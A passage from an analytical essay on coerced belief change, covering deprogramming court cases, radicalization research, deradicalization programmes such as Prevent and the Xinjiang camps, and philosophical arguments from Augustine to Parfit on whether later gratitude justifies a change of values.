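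In *Scott v. Ross* (1998), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the network's appeal and then declined to rehear the case. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, joined by six colleagues. He did not defend the abduction, but he objected to holding the network liable for an unpaid volunteer's act when it had not known about the abduction and had a policy against illegal deprogramming. He thought courts could destroy any campaigning organization this way. The majority had relied on evidence that the network's members routinely referred callers to deprogrammers, including some who used force. Kozinski replied that this evidence proved little, because deprogramming a minor without his consent is lawful if the parents agree and nobody uses violence.

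His reply shows how much the lawfulness of deprogramming depends on age. The same deprogrammer worked on three brothers from the same church at their mother's request, and he broke the law only with the eldest. The law lets parents shape a child's religion in ways they may not use on an adult.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1999. The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) reported that by then the network had disbanded and opponents of its old positions had taken over its name. Landa's referral had ruined the network, whose ban on involuntary deprogramming had not extended to volunteers like her.

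### Suing the recruiters

Courts also had to decide what to do about recruiters who lie. In January 1979 two men approached David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a San Francisco bus stop and invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night he rode in a van to a farm at Boonville, where lectures, exercise and discussions filled every day and a member of the group accompanied him everywhere, even to the bathroom. He asked about a religious connection again, and a member denied it. On the twelfth day someone finally told him that he was with the Unification Church. He was angry, but he stayed, gave the church $6,000 and joined. Some months later, deprogrammers hired by his parents abducted him as he left the California bar examination, and three days after that he left the church.

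Tracy Leal, who was 19, had a similar experience that summer. She asked her hosts outright whether they were "Moonies", but they did not admit it until 22 days after they first met her. Deprogrammers later seized her too. She and Molko then sued the church.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*, the lower courts threw the case out because they thought no court could examine the church's recruiting without examining its doctrine. The Supreme Court of California disagreed in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) and allowed the claims for fraud, emotional distress and the return of Molko's money to go to trial. American law protects religious belief absolutely, but it does not give conduct the same protection, even when a belief inspires it. Molko and Leal said the church taught "Heavenly Deception", under which it is acceptable to lie to people so that they will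 hear the message. The court could hold the church liable for lying without judging that teaching.

The court distinguished the earlier custody case on similar grounds. The orders in that case would have removed believers from their community and subjected them to an attempt to erase their faith. A fraud claim by former members would leave current members free to worship, preach and raise money, and would only discourage one way of finding recruits. The court also thought that making brainwashing a crime, authorizing involuntary deprogramming or adopting Delgado's consent requirement would each burden religion more than a claim for damages would.

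But the ruling was somewhat less neutral about belief than this suggests. Both plaintiffs knew the church's name before they formally joined, and the church argued that this knowledge undid the earlier deception. In response, they had to claim that coercive persuasion had already left them unable to respond to the truth. Their claim follows Delgado's argument almost exactly, and the court decided only that a jury could hear it. The dissenting judge, Carl Anderson, adopted Shapiro's reply. He pointed out that during his first week Molko had threatened to hit a member who was following him around, and that Molko kept doubting that Sun Myung Moon was the Messiah. These facts suggest that Molko could still think for himself. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided the question.

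A simpler claim would have avoided the need to prove that a recruit's later faith was not her own. Someone who spends 12 days at a farm because her hosts lied about who they were has lost those days, whatever her state of mind at the end. She could ask for compensation for them, but the sum would be small and would leave out the months of membership that Molko and Leal most regretted.

The court rejected Leal's further claim that the church had falsely imprisoned her. She admitted that she could have walked out, and said she stayed because she believed her family would be damned if she left. The judges held that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

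### Spain and Japan

European judges reached a similar result about confinement. In June 1984, police in Catalonia searched the homes of suspected sect members. A judge ordered them released into the care of their families, but the police took them to a hotel, where guards shut them in their rooms and members of an anti-sect group tried to deprogram them for about ten days. In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that this had violated their right to liberty. It saw no need to rule separately on freedom of thought. The best-known European judgment on deprogramming therefore rests on the confinement, and would have come out the same if no one had tried to change the captives' beliefs.

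In the United States the captors were nearly always private individuals, and the dispute was about whether the state would excuse them. In Catalonia officials had taken part, and a state that hands people over to deprogrammers is responsible even if volunteers do the persuading.

Toru Goto, a Japanese member of the Unification Church, seems to have endured the longest confinement for which a court has awarded damages. His family held him in a series of flats for more than 12 years, until February 2008, while a professional deprogrammer and a Protestant pastor tried at various times, without success, to talk him out of his faith. Prosecutors declined to bring charges. Goto sued, and in 2014 the Tokyo High Court ordered his relatives to pay about 22 million yen and held the deprogrammer and the pastor liable for part of it. Japan's Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 2015.

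Goto's victory is consistent with the Japanese courts' later dissolution of his church. The church's treatment of its donors and the terrible suffering that deprogrammers inflicted on some of its members were separate issues.

### Means and doctrines

Most of these rulings fit one rule, which applies to recruiters and deprogrammers alike. A court may act against anyone who tries to change an adult's beliefs by means that would be wrongful whatever the beliefs were, such as confining her, lying to her about their identity, or taking her money by undue influence. It may not act on the ground that the doctrine is false or strange, or treat the conversion itself as proof that she is of unsound mind. If she cannot look after herself, the ordinary law on mental illness applies to her as to anyone else. Peterson's case is the main exception to the rule.

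Civil courts have applied the rule more reliably than criminal courts. Patrick was acquitted in two of his trials and Ross in his, and Goto's captors never stood trial. People who sympathize with desperate parents seem more willing to make them or their agents pay damages than to send them to prison. This is understandable, but it leaves captives dependent on finding a lawyer and the money for a lawsuit. The groups that paid for such suits, as The Way did for Peterson, also had interests of their own.

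The rule works best when the means can be described without mentioning the doctrine, as a locked door can. Leal's fear for her family can't be described that way, because it came from what the church taught, and it kept her in the church. Molko learned during his training that his parents were agents of Satan, and refused to go home with them even briefly. A court that won't judge any doctrine can't judge such teachings, although they can separate a convert from her family about as effectively as distance does. The French offence of psychological subjection could perhaps apply to a leader who kept repeating such threats, but a court in California would first have to separate the pressure from the doctrine.

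## Is radicalization the same kind of change, and what happens when states try to reverse it?

The Californian judges would not examine the doctrine that kept Tracy Leal in the Unification Church. Governments are much less reluctant when they think a doctrine leads people to kill. Many now run programmes meant to change the beliefs of militants or of people who might become militants. Whether such programmes are justified depends partly on how people come to hold extremist beliefs and how closely those beliefs are tied to violence.

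### Belief and action

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many researchers pictured radicalization as a single path from grievance to terrorism. One well-known model was a narrowing staircase. Analysts at the New York Police Department described four stages and treated violence as the natural result of a jihadist ideology. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) objected that such models explain very little about the step from opinion to action, which most people with radical opinions never take.

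They proposed two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at its base, then sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top the few who feel personally obliged to take part in it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who attack civilians. Someone can be high on one pyramid and low on the other, and can skip levels on either.

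According to ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology*, about 100,000 American Muslims think suicide attacks on civilians are often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam, but officials regard fewer than 1,000 people as security threats. Many others join militant groups without holding radical ideas, for comradeship, status, revenge or escape from their problems.

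These figures are consistent with radical opinions greatly raising the risk that someone turns violent, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. But such opinions would still be a very poor way of predicting who will turn violent. A government that set out to change the minds of all 100,000 would be interfering with at least 99 people who posed no threat for each one who did.

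Few studies have compared violent and non-violent people who share a cause. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, which compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslim radicals who had not turned to violence. Both groups distrusted their governments and felt somewhat excluded from society. The terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam and were less likely to have been to university, held a job or joined a political protest. The researchers relied on court records and news reports for the terrorists but interviewed most of the radicals, which may explain some of the difference in how well each group seemed to understand Islam.

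### The need to matter

In *To the Fringe and Back* (2017), the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues argue that most people are moderate because their needs limit one another. Someone may want glory, but she also wants to stay alive and see her family. In their account, extremism begins when one need becomes strong enough to override the others. In violent extremism, this is the need for significance, meaning the wish to matter and be respected. Humiliation or a chance to become a hero can trigger it.

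A narrative and a network also help direct this need towards violence. According to the narrative, such as a jihadist ideology, fighting for the cause will make a person matter. The network consists of people she respects, who endorse the narrative and reward her for acting on it. The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, and one member of their suicide unit told interviewers that family and relationships were forgotten in the unit.

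The same factors can also lead people out of extremism. Someone may marry and find that other things matter again, make new friends, or realize that violence has not brought the respect he wanted. Kruglanski and colleagues think extremism is hard to keep up and so tends not to last, though they also cite an average membership of ten years in militant far-right organisations.

Their theory applies to far more than violence. They count Mother Teresa and Albert Schweitzer as extreme, because few people give up so much for others. On this account, a saint and a bomber might have gone through much the same psychological change. The theory's weakness is that "significance" is very broad. Revenge, comradeship and religious duty can all be redescribed as ways of gaining significance, so it is hard to think of a recruit who would count as evidence against the theory.

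### How close is this to conversion?

In 2002 the political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz studied al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group. As McCauley and Moskalenko summarize his findings, an experience such as discrimination first opened a recruit to new ideas. He then got to know activists, accepted the group's leader as the only true interpreter of Islam, and finally came to believe that his salvation depended on supporting jihad. Apart from the content of the beliefs, this process is close to the one Lofland and Stark described among the early followers of the Unification Church.

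The psychiatrist Marc Sageman found that friendship and family ties were central among 172 participants in anti-Western jihad, and some people took up the ideology only after joining. Mental illness doesn't seem to set terrorists apart from others of similar background either. The research has the same weakness as research on conversion, since it usually starts with known terrorists and looks back for what they had in common.

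Becoming a jihadist is often a conversion, and it happens in much the same way as other conversions, through other people's company and a new account of what life is for. Some militants' values hardly change, though. Violent radicalization differs from religious conversion in the harm it does to third parties. The police may arrest a man who is building a bomb without asking how he came to want one. His plan justifies stopping him, but it doesn't show that anyone changed his beliefs in an unacceptable way, since he may have reached them alone after years of careful reading.

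A recruiter who cuts a 15-year-old girl off from her family and lies to her about life under Islamic State wrongs her even if she never hurts anybody. Other people are radicalized without being manipulated. Officials who call every radicalized person "vulnerable" make it easy to miss this difference, because the word suggests that somebody must have taken advantage of them.

### Stopping violence or changing beliefs

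The psychologist John Horgan distinguished two aims a programme might have, disengagement and deradicalization. Disengagement means moving to a less violent role or giving up violence altogether, whatever the person still believes. Deradicalization is a change in those beliefs. The research firm NSI defines it as a shift in attitude away from supporting violence, which does not require giving up the whole outlook. By this definition, a Tamil who still wants a separate state but no longer thinks anyone should kill for it has deradicalized.

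Whether a program aims to prevent violence or to change beliefs matters morally, because a state already requires everyone to refrain from violence. It has no similar right to require particular beliefs, and human rights law gives absolute protection to the freedom to hold a belief. Officials may argue with a prisoner about his beliefs, as anyone may, but if his release depends on his answer, they are also pressuring him to agree.

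Some specialists still think that programmes have to target belief. ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, points out that the programmes often cited as successes dealt with groups that were already fading, while Islamic State's ideas have outlived its territory. A man who has only stopped fighting might start again when he gets the chance. CREST's *Guide to deradicalisation disengagement programming* treats a change of attitude as one of several routes to disengagement, to be offered at a suitable moment. At the other extreme, McCauley suggests in *ABC Model* (2020) that giving up on changing opinions may make it easier to change conduct. This is plausible, since a militant may well be more willing to accept help from people who don't ask him to renounce his religion, but nobody has tested it properly.

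### The Tamil Tigers after their defeat

The best-known evidence that a programme changed beliefs comes from Sri Lanka. After the army defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009, the government detained surviving fighters and gave many of them counselling, classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, and mentoring by successful Tamils, including athletes and film stars. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova, Kruglanski and colleagues, 2017) compared 490 detainees who went through the full programme with 111 who received a minimal version.

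Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that the detainees answered the same questions at the beginning and end of a year. Five measured support for violent extremism, and 11 measured shame, humiliation and feelings of insignificance. Support for extremism fell further among those in the full programme. The McCain Institute reports that weaker feelings of insignificance were associated with lower support for extremism and less nostalgia for life in the Tigers, as Kruglanski's theory predicts. The researchers then compared 179 released fighters with 144 similar Tamils who had never fought, and found that the former fighters were less extreme.

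Hardly any other study in this field has both a comparison group and before-and-after measurements. But assignment to the two versions was not random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The detainees also answered questions about their loyalty while the state held them, so they may have been careful about what they said. Equal caution in both groups would not explain why the full programme did better, but detainees in the full programme had also had more practice in hearing what officials wanted.

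Surprisingly, former Tigers gave more moderate answers after release than their neighbours did. The programme may have made them more moderate, or they may have been more tired of the war than people who had seen less of it. They may also have hidden their views, because security forces were still watching them and they had more to lose than their neighbours by giving a wrong answer. The study can't separate these explanations.

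Former fighters who had stayed in touch with one another were more extreme. This might mean that old comrades keep the ideology alive, or that the most committed seek each other out. The defeat must also have changed minds, because the Tigers' cause had become hopeless. The conflict research programme XCEPT (2022) accepts that there is good evidence of success in Sri Lanka but, because of the defeat, doubts that the approach would work elsewhere. *Terrorist de-radicalization shows promise, comprehensive study finds* (2010) describes a comparison of 15 countries, which likewise concluded that programmes work best once the militants have lost political momentum.

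### Saudi Arabia and Aarhus

Hellman's *Navigating Pathways Toward Deradicalization and Rehabilitation* compares programmes in Saudi Arabia and Denmark, which make nearly opposite choices about whether to target ideology or behaviour.

Saudi Arabia began its deradicalization programme in 2004. Clerics debate Islamic law with prisoners and try to show them that they have misunderstood it. Prisoners also see psychologists, and the state helps them with money, jobs and sometimes marriage. Their relatives share responsibility for their conduct after release. Officials initially reported that only one or two per cent were rearrested. Most of the first participants had supported militants but not carried out attacks, so many would probably have stayed out of trouble anyway.

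The results looked much worse with more committed men. In 2010 a senior Saudi official, Abdulrahman al-Hadlaq, said that about 25 of some 120 former Guantanamo Bay prisoners had returned to militancy after the programme. One graduate, Said al-Shihri, became deputy leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen. A rate of about a fifth does not prove the programme failed, because nobody knows how many would have returned without it. All these numbers come from the Saudi government, which runs the programme, and outsiders cannot check them.

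The police and city council in Aarhus, Denmark, help people who want to leave extremist circles and people who have returned from fighting in Syria. Mentors talk with them about their lives and plans, and the city may help with housing, education or work. Taking part is voluntary and does not protect anyone from prosecution. The programme does not teach an official version of Islam, and participants may keep very conservative beliefs as long as they pursue them lawfully.

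About 30 people had left Aarhus for Syria by the end of 2013, and reportedly only one left in 2014. Supporters credit the programme and the city's talks with a mosque that many of the travellers had attended. But the pool of people who wanted to go was small, and the most eager had already left. Aarhus is a useful example of how a state can try to prevent violence without demanding a change of faith, but it is weak evidence that this approach works better.

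### What low reoffending rates can show

Few terrorists reoffend. Of 196 people convicted of terrorism offences whom Britain released between 2013 and 2019, six (about 3 per cent) later committed another. This low rate makes programmes to reverse radicalization very hard to evaluate.

Suppose that 3 per cent of convicted terrorists would return to terrorism without any programme. A useless programme could then truthfully announce that 97 per cent of its graduates had stayed out of terrorism. If it had only 50 graduates, there would be more than a one in five chance that none of them reoffended. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a programme that halved the rate, researchers would need about 1,500 people in the programme and as many outside it. No western country has nearly that many convicted terrorists to study. Some reoffending also goes undetected, because terrorists work in secret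 and some graduates go abroad.

Evaluators therefore often ask participants whether they have changed their minds, and participants have a strong reason to say yes. Captives of deprogrammers pretended to agree so that they could get away, and a prisoner whose release date depends on an interview has a similar motive. Usman Khan took part in programmes for terrorism offenders in prison and after his release, and appeared to be cooperating. In November 2019 he killed two people at a prisoner education event in London. He may have pretended throughout, or he may have changed for a while and then changed back, and his supervisors would have seen the same behaviour in either case.

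It would help to ask people about their beliefs again years later, when their sentences are over and the person asking has no power over them. XCEPT suggests interviewing large samples of participants and staff and following up for more than five years, but found that researchers rarely manage this.

Reviews of the evidence are cautious. *Rehabilitating the Terrorists* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) found no agreement on what counts as success, or even as reform. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025) reports on a systematic review of programmes that assess people individually and plan support for each person. A fair amount is known about how to run such programmes, including the importance of trust between staff and participants, but whether they work "remains poorly understood". *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*,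 a scoping review, found that many programmes offer "psychological counseling or support" without explaining what it involves or what it is for. *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that only about half of practitioners measure progress with standard tools or criteria fixed in advance.

We don't know whether deradicalisation programmes work, and some may be working well. But staff are poor judges of their own results. The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes 'ineffective'* reports that many British projects had claimed success rates above 90 per cent before an outside body, the Behavioural Insights Team, tested them in 2018.

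### Britain's Prevent programme

Britain's Prevent programme tries to reach people before they commit a crime. Schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have a legal duty to try to stop people being drawn into terrorism, and staff who are worried about someone can refer him to the police. If specialist officers think he is at risk, they pass the case to Channel, a panel chaired by the local council. Its members may include teachers, health workers and police. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the panel can offer mentoring, theological guidance, education or careers advice. A referral does not lead to a criminal record. Channel needs the person's consent, or a parent or guardian's if he is under 18.

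The latest figures for England and Wales come from the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) and from later statistics reported in ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. The years they cover overlap by six months.

| | Year to March 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 8,778 | 10,293 |
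| Discussed by a Channel panel | 1,727 | 2,159 |
| Adopted as Channel cases | 1,472 | 1,810 |
| Consented to support, where recorded | 55% | 56% |

More than four in ten refused, which is fairly good evidence that people can refuse in practice. The choice is not entirely free, since the police may go on managing the risk from someone who turns Channel down. In addition, 37 per cent of the cases adopted in the year to September 2025 concerned children aged 11 to 15, whose parents could consent for them.

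Defenders of Prevent stress that it is cheap and offers help before anyone gets hurt. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found evidence in *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) that Prevent does some good for the people it supports. But the auditors thought it inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism, so they could not reach a normal verdict on value for money.

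Ministers claim more than this. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that Prevent had moved more than 6,000 people away from violent ideologies, according to The National's *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme* (2026). That seems to be the number of people who received support, whatever the result. About five weeks earlier, the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) had said that over 5,700 people had consented to interventions since 2015.

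The published success rate has a similar problem. Of the 1,123 Channel cases from the year to March 2025 that had closed, the Home Office says 85 per cent ended with no further concern about radicalization. But 616 people in that year's adopted cases had refused support. Even if all 174 cases that closed through withdrawal and all 349 cases still open involved refusals, at least 93 people who refused support must be among the successes. If officials closed every refused case, as their rules require, the number is at least 442, nearly half of the 949 successes. The Home Office says the successes include people whom a panel adopted only to find out whether they were at risk. Channel did not change these people's minds, though they may be harmless. The auditors' press release, *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*, gives a lower figure of 58 per cent for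 people leaving Channel with no further counter-terrorism concerns in 2024-25.

Critics complain that Prevent treats people who have done nothing as future criminals. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, calls it a "pre-crime" programme and says some people may never learn they were referred. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79 per cent of the 4,715 referrals of children in 2024-25 closed without progressing through the programme. An independent commission under Sir Declan Morgan wanted to replace the whole approach with ordinary local work against violence, according to GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*.

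Others complain that Prevent misses dangerous people. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, had been referred three times, but officials closed his case because he had no distinct ideology. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) also reviews the case of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014 and who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021. Ali met a mentor once and hid his beliefs, and the further meetings the police had commissioned never took place. He later said he had just agreed with everything so that he would be left alone.

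It is hard to satisfy both sets of critics. Killers are so rare that any threshold low enough to catch most of them will also bring in thousands of harmless teenagers. The case for lowering the threshold depends on how much harm a referral does, and people disagree sharply about that.

Much of Prevent's work is also not deradicalization. Only 30 per cent of referrals in the year to September 2025 involved a clear, dominant extremist ideology, compared with 73 per cent in 2017. A lonely boy who watches videos of massacres, for example, may badly need help but have no extremist belief to give up.

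### Xinjiang

From 2017 the Chinese government detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the north-western region of Xinjiang, in what it called vocational education and training centres. Outside estimates run to a million people or more. The government described the centres as schools where people influenced by extremism learned Chinese, law and a trade and went through deradicalization. It pointed to earlier terrorist attacks, some of which had killed dozens, and said there had been none since December 2016.

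A 2017 regional regulation listed face veils, "abnormal" beards and refusing to watch state television among the signs of extremism. Many peaceful believers do these things, so officials looking for people some way up the opinion pyramid often found people who were merely devout.

In an assessment published on 31 August 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and that accounts of torture and ill-treatment were credible. It also said that the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. The office had studied official documents and interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in such facilities since 2016. Former detainees said they could not leave, and one described having to sing patriotic songs all day until it hurt.

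China replied that the assessment relied on lies from hostile sources, and that the centres were lawful and protected trainees' rights. It had announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated". Its ambassador in London, Liu Xiaoming, had compared the centres to Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme. The British programme can also be compulsory, but according to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2019), it began with people on probation after a conviction for terrorism or a connected offence. Most people in the Xinjiang centres had not been tried, and some were there because of how they prayed or dressed.

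On tours that officials arranged in 2019, trainees told foreign journalists that extremist ideas had infected them and that they had come voluntarily to be cured. A 2017 directive, later published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, required staff to score inmates on their ideological transformation and to keep them for at least a year. The Chinese embassy in London called it a fabrication. If the directive is genuine, trainees' release depended on showing the kind of change they described to visitors. People who spoke to UN investigators aren't a fair sample either, since those who had been won over would have little reason to come forward, but they were at least not speaking in front of their guards.

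## Does later approval justify a change of values?

Some trainees praised the Xinjiang centres to visiting journalists, and many readers will suspect that they were reciting. But if one of them meant it, and still meant it years later in another country, his gratitude would seem to give some support to the change in his values. Defenders of forced conversion have relied on such gratitude for at least sixteen centuries.

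### Augustine's grateful converts

In 408 Augustine, the Catholic bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, wrote to Vincentius, who led a small branch of the Donatists. The Donatists had split from the Catholics about a century earlier over who was the rightful bishop of Carthage. Emperors had tried to end the split with fines, exile and limits on the Donatists' rights to make wills and to trade. Vincentius objected that nobody should be forced into righteousness.

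In *Letter 93*, Augustine replied that he had once thought the same, because he feared that coercion would fill the church with people who only pretended to be Catholics. His colleagues had changed his mind by pointing to the results. His own town had been wholly Donatist until fear of the imperial laws converted it, and its people now hated Donatism so much that nobody would have guessed they had ever been Donatists.

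He reports what such converts said. Some had wanted to join for a long time and thanked God for ending their delay. Some had known that the Catholics were right but could not break with custom. Some had believed false stories about Catholic worship and learned the truth only when the law forced them into Catholic churches. Some had thought it made no difference which church a Christian belonged to. Others had neither known the truth nor wanted to learn it until fear of worldly losses made them look into it.

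Augustine counts all these people together, but they were grateful for different things. Those who had already wanted to join were pushed towards something they approved of, much as some of Margaret Singer's clients said they had been hoping for a deprogramming. Those who had believed false stories learned they were wrong about a fact. Only the indifferent ones seem to have come to care about something new, and their gratitude is the hardest to weigh.

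Augustine also compares the Donatists to a man delirious with fever, who sees the friend tying him down as an enemy but thanks him after recovering. The comparison is persuasive because the man regains the outlook he had before the fever and judges his friend by it. But most Donatists had no earlier Catholic outlook to regain. Augustine says that many belonged to the sect only because they had been born into it.

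The converts' reports may also be unreliable. We have them only from Augustine, and the laws were still in force, so a convert who told his bishop that he resented them might have suffered for it. Vincentius could point out that coercion failed with many others. Augustine answered that doctors do not give up medicine because some patients are incurable. That is true of medicine, but if everyone who still resents the treatment counts as incurable, no amount of resentment could show that the treatment was wrong.

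Without the theology, the argument from gratitude runs as follows:

1. The changed person sincerely holds her new beliefs or values.
2. She sincerely approves of the change.
3. A person's sincere approval of a change in herself has authority, so that it settles whether the change was legitimate.
4. So the change was legitimate.

Augustine would have rejected the third premise. He wrote that coercion should be judged by whether the thing someone is coerced into is good or bad. For him, the converts' gratitude answered the old worry that they were only pretending to believe, and the truth of Catholic teaching justified coercing them. Anyone who does not share his certainty needs the third premise. The Minnesota court in *Peterson v. Sorlien* came close to adopting it when it treated a captive's later assent as a defence.

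The premise has strange results in the five standard cases. If all five people sincerely approve of their changes, then all five changes are legitimate, including the detainee's. The recruit to the high-pressure group and the former member whom deprogrammers confined could be the same woman, a year apart. She was glad to have joined, and is now glad that she was confined until she left. The premise makes both changes legitimate, even though she sincerely begged the deprogrammers to let her go. These results don't contradict each other, but they mean that anyone may change her values in any way, and by any means, as long as she sincerely approves afterwards.

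### Can force produce a sincere belief?

The argument from later approval fails if coerced converts are always pretending. Locke, in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), thought that they must be, because the understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force". A ruler can seize a man's estate or imprison him, but penalties do not show him that anything is true, and only "light and evidence" can change his opinion. In Locke's view, a man who conforms without believing adds hypocrisy to his other sins, so the ruler has done his soul no good.

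Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered the next year in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*. He agreed that force cannot convince anyone by itself. But he said that most people take up their religion from education or admiration for somebody, without examining it. They then grow fond of it because it is theirs, study only their own side of the argument, and will not listen to gentle persuasion. Proast argued that force helps "indirectly and at a distance" with such people. If the law makes their position uncomfortable, they may at last consider the arguments on the other side, which can then convince them in the ordinary way.

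Proast was right that force can change beliefs indirectly. Deprogrammers locked a member in a room with people who argued with her, and that was often enough to get her to leave the group. They mostly did not claim that the confinement itself convinced anyone. Some captives only pretended to be persuaded, but it is hard to believe that everyone who stayed out for years or campaigned against their old group was pretending. Locke's claim that force cannot change belief holds for a bare threat, but not for force that controls what a person hears and whom she can talk to.

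Proast wanted just enough force to make ordinary people weigh their religion carefully. He ruled out burnings, maiming, confiscated estates and filthy prisons, partly because such cruelty makes people reject the persecutor's religion without considering it. But Locke pointed out in his later letters that the penalties would not depend on whether someone had thought carefully. A dissenter who had considered the matter for years and remained a dissenter would still be penalized, while a lazy member of the official church who had never considered it would not. The law would reward people for reaching a particular conclusion, even though its stated purpose was to make them consider the arguments. Deprogramming had the same defect, since the person being deprogrammed could usually end it by giving in but not by listening attentively and disagreeing.

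John William Tate thinks that Locke, in answering Proast, abandoned his argument that force is useless for producing belief, though he had others to fall back on. Edwin Curley finds the arguments in Locke's original letter often deeply flawed and is surprised that they have persuaded so many people. Coercion sometimes does work, and the people it works on may be as sincere as anybody, so its opponents should not rest their case on its being ineffective.

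### Every persecutor can find grateful converts

Locke also argued against forced conversion on the assumption that penalties can change minds. There is only one true religion, he said, and the princes of the world disagree about which it is. If each prince forces his own religion on his subjects, one country will be right and the rest will lead their people to destruction, so people's eternal fate will depend on where they were born.

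The French Protestant Pierre Bayle made a similar point against Augustine. In 1685 Louis XIV withdrew legal protection from France's Protestants, and French Catholics cited Augustine's letters to justify the persecution. Bayle's *A philosophical commentary on these words of the Gospel*, which he began to publish in 1686, devotes one of its four parts to those letters. Another part argues that heretics and the orthodox have an equal right to persecute each other. Every sect considers itself orthodox, so every sect will persecute if the orthodox are allowed to.

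A persecutor can reply to Bayle that he is right and the others are wrong. If so, the rule "the true church may use force" permits only him to use it, however many others wrongly invoke the rule. Augustine says much the same when he compares Pharaoh with Moses, who both treated the Israelites harshly but for opposite reasons. Bayle's argument does not refute this reply, but it does give a good practical reason not to live by such a rule.

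His point is much more damaging to the argument from gratitude. A persecutor who appeals to the truth can at least say that he has something his rivals lack, but they may all have grateful converts. Augustine's own letter contains an example, where he taunts Vincentius with the fact that the main body of Donatists had used the imperial authorities against its own breakaway groups. Had the Donatists done this for long enough, children of those groups would surely have grown up thankful for their return to the true Donatist church. Some people came out of Chinese prisons still sympathetic to their captors, and some people who were deprogrammed are glad of it. If sincere gratitude is enough to justify a change of values, it justifies what the Donatists, the Chinese captors and the deprogrammers all did.

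Bayle holds that coercing someone's conscience is wrong even when it succeeds in changing her beliefs. He rightly objects to what the persecutor does to her before she has any new opinion to express, but this leaves open how to judge that opinion once she has it.

### The Russian nobleman

The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case in which a person's opinion before the change also seems to matter a great deal. As *Parfit and the Russians* quotes it from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind and asks for it.

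He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists, and that the man asking her to revoke the document is "only his corrupted later self". He later loses them. In Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), he then inherits, asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She believes he cannot, because the man she made the promise to is gone.

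Many people sympathize with the wife. If she is right, a person's later approval does not automatically cancel what he wanted before, even though he is, by any ordinary test, the same man, with the same name and memories. The middle-aged landowner no doubt thinks he has grown up. His wife can believe he is sincere without treating his opinion of the change as decisive.

The earlier self does not necessarily have the last word either. In a version of Parfit's case with the politics reversed, a young reactionary fears that his views will soften and makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. Ten years later he is ashamed of owning people and begs her to let him free them. Few of us would want her to refuse. Our sympathy for the young man in Parfit's version may therefore come from liking his ideals, in which case it reflects our politics more than our view of promises. Parfit's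 young man also knew less than his older self, since he had never owned an estate, and people sometimes learn from experience that their early ideals were foolish.

Suppose a devoted member of a religious commune asks her friends to promise that they will lock her in if she ever wants to leave, because she would then be under Satan's influence. A year later she wants to leave. Her friends must let her go, whatever they promised and whatever she used to think. So the later person does have authority over where she lives, whom she sees and what she believes from now on.

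A convert's authority over her own life now doesn't give her authority to decide whether other people treated her acceptably in the past. If she is glad that recruiters deceived her, she is entitled to stay in the group, and nobody may force her out on the ground that the deception was wrong. Others may still say that it was wrong, and try to stop the recruiters from deceiving the next guest. The third premise of the argument from gratitude is appealing largely because people do have the first kind of authority, but it implies that they also have the second.

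### Ulysses and the song

Even if later approval has no authority, it might be good evidence, because only the changed person has lived on both sides of the change. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives the best-known reasons to be careful with such evidence.

A transformative experience, in L. A. Paul's sense, teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and changes her core values. Becoming religious after a life of scepticism can do both.

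Paul's *The Paradox of Empathy* illustrates the difficulty by changing the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. In Homer, the Sirens' song makes sailors wreck their ships. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The song deranges him and he shouts orders that nobody can hear, but he recovers once the ship has passed the island. In Homer's version, the earlier and later Ulysses agree, and they are right to disregard the man at the mast. Augustine's example of the fever patient has the same structure.

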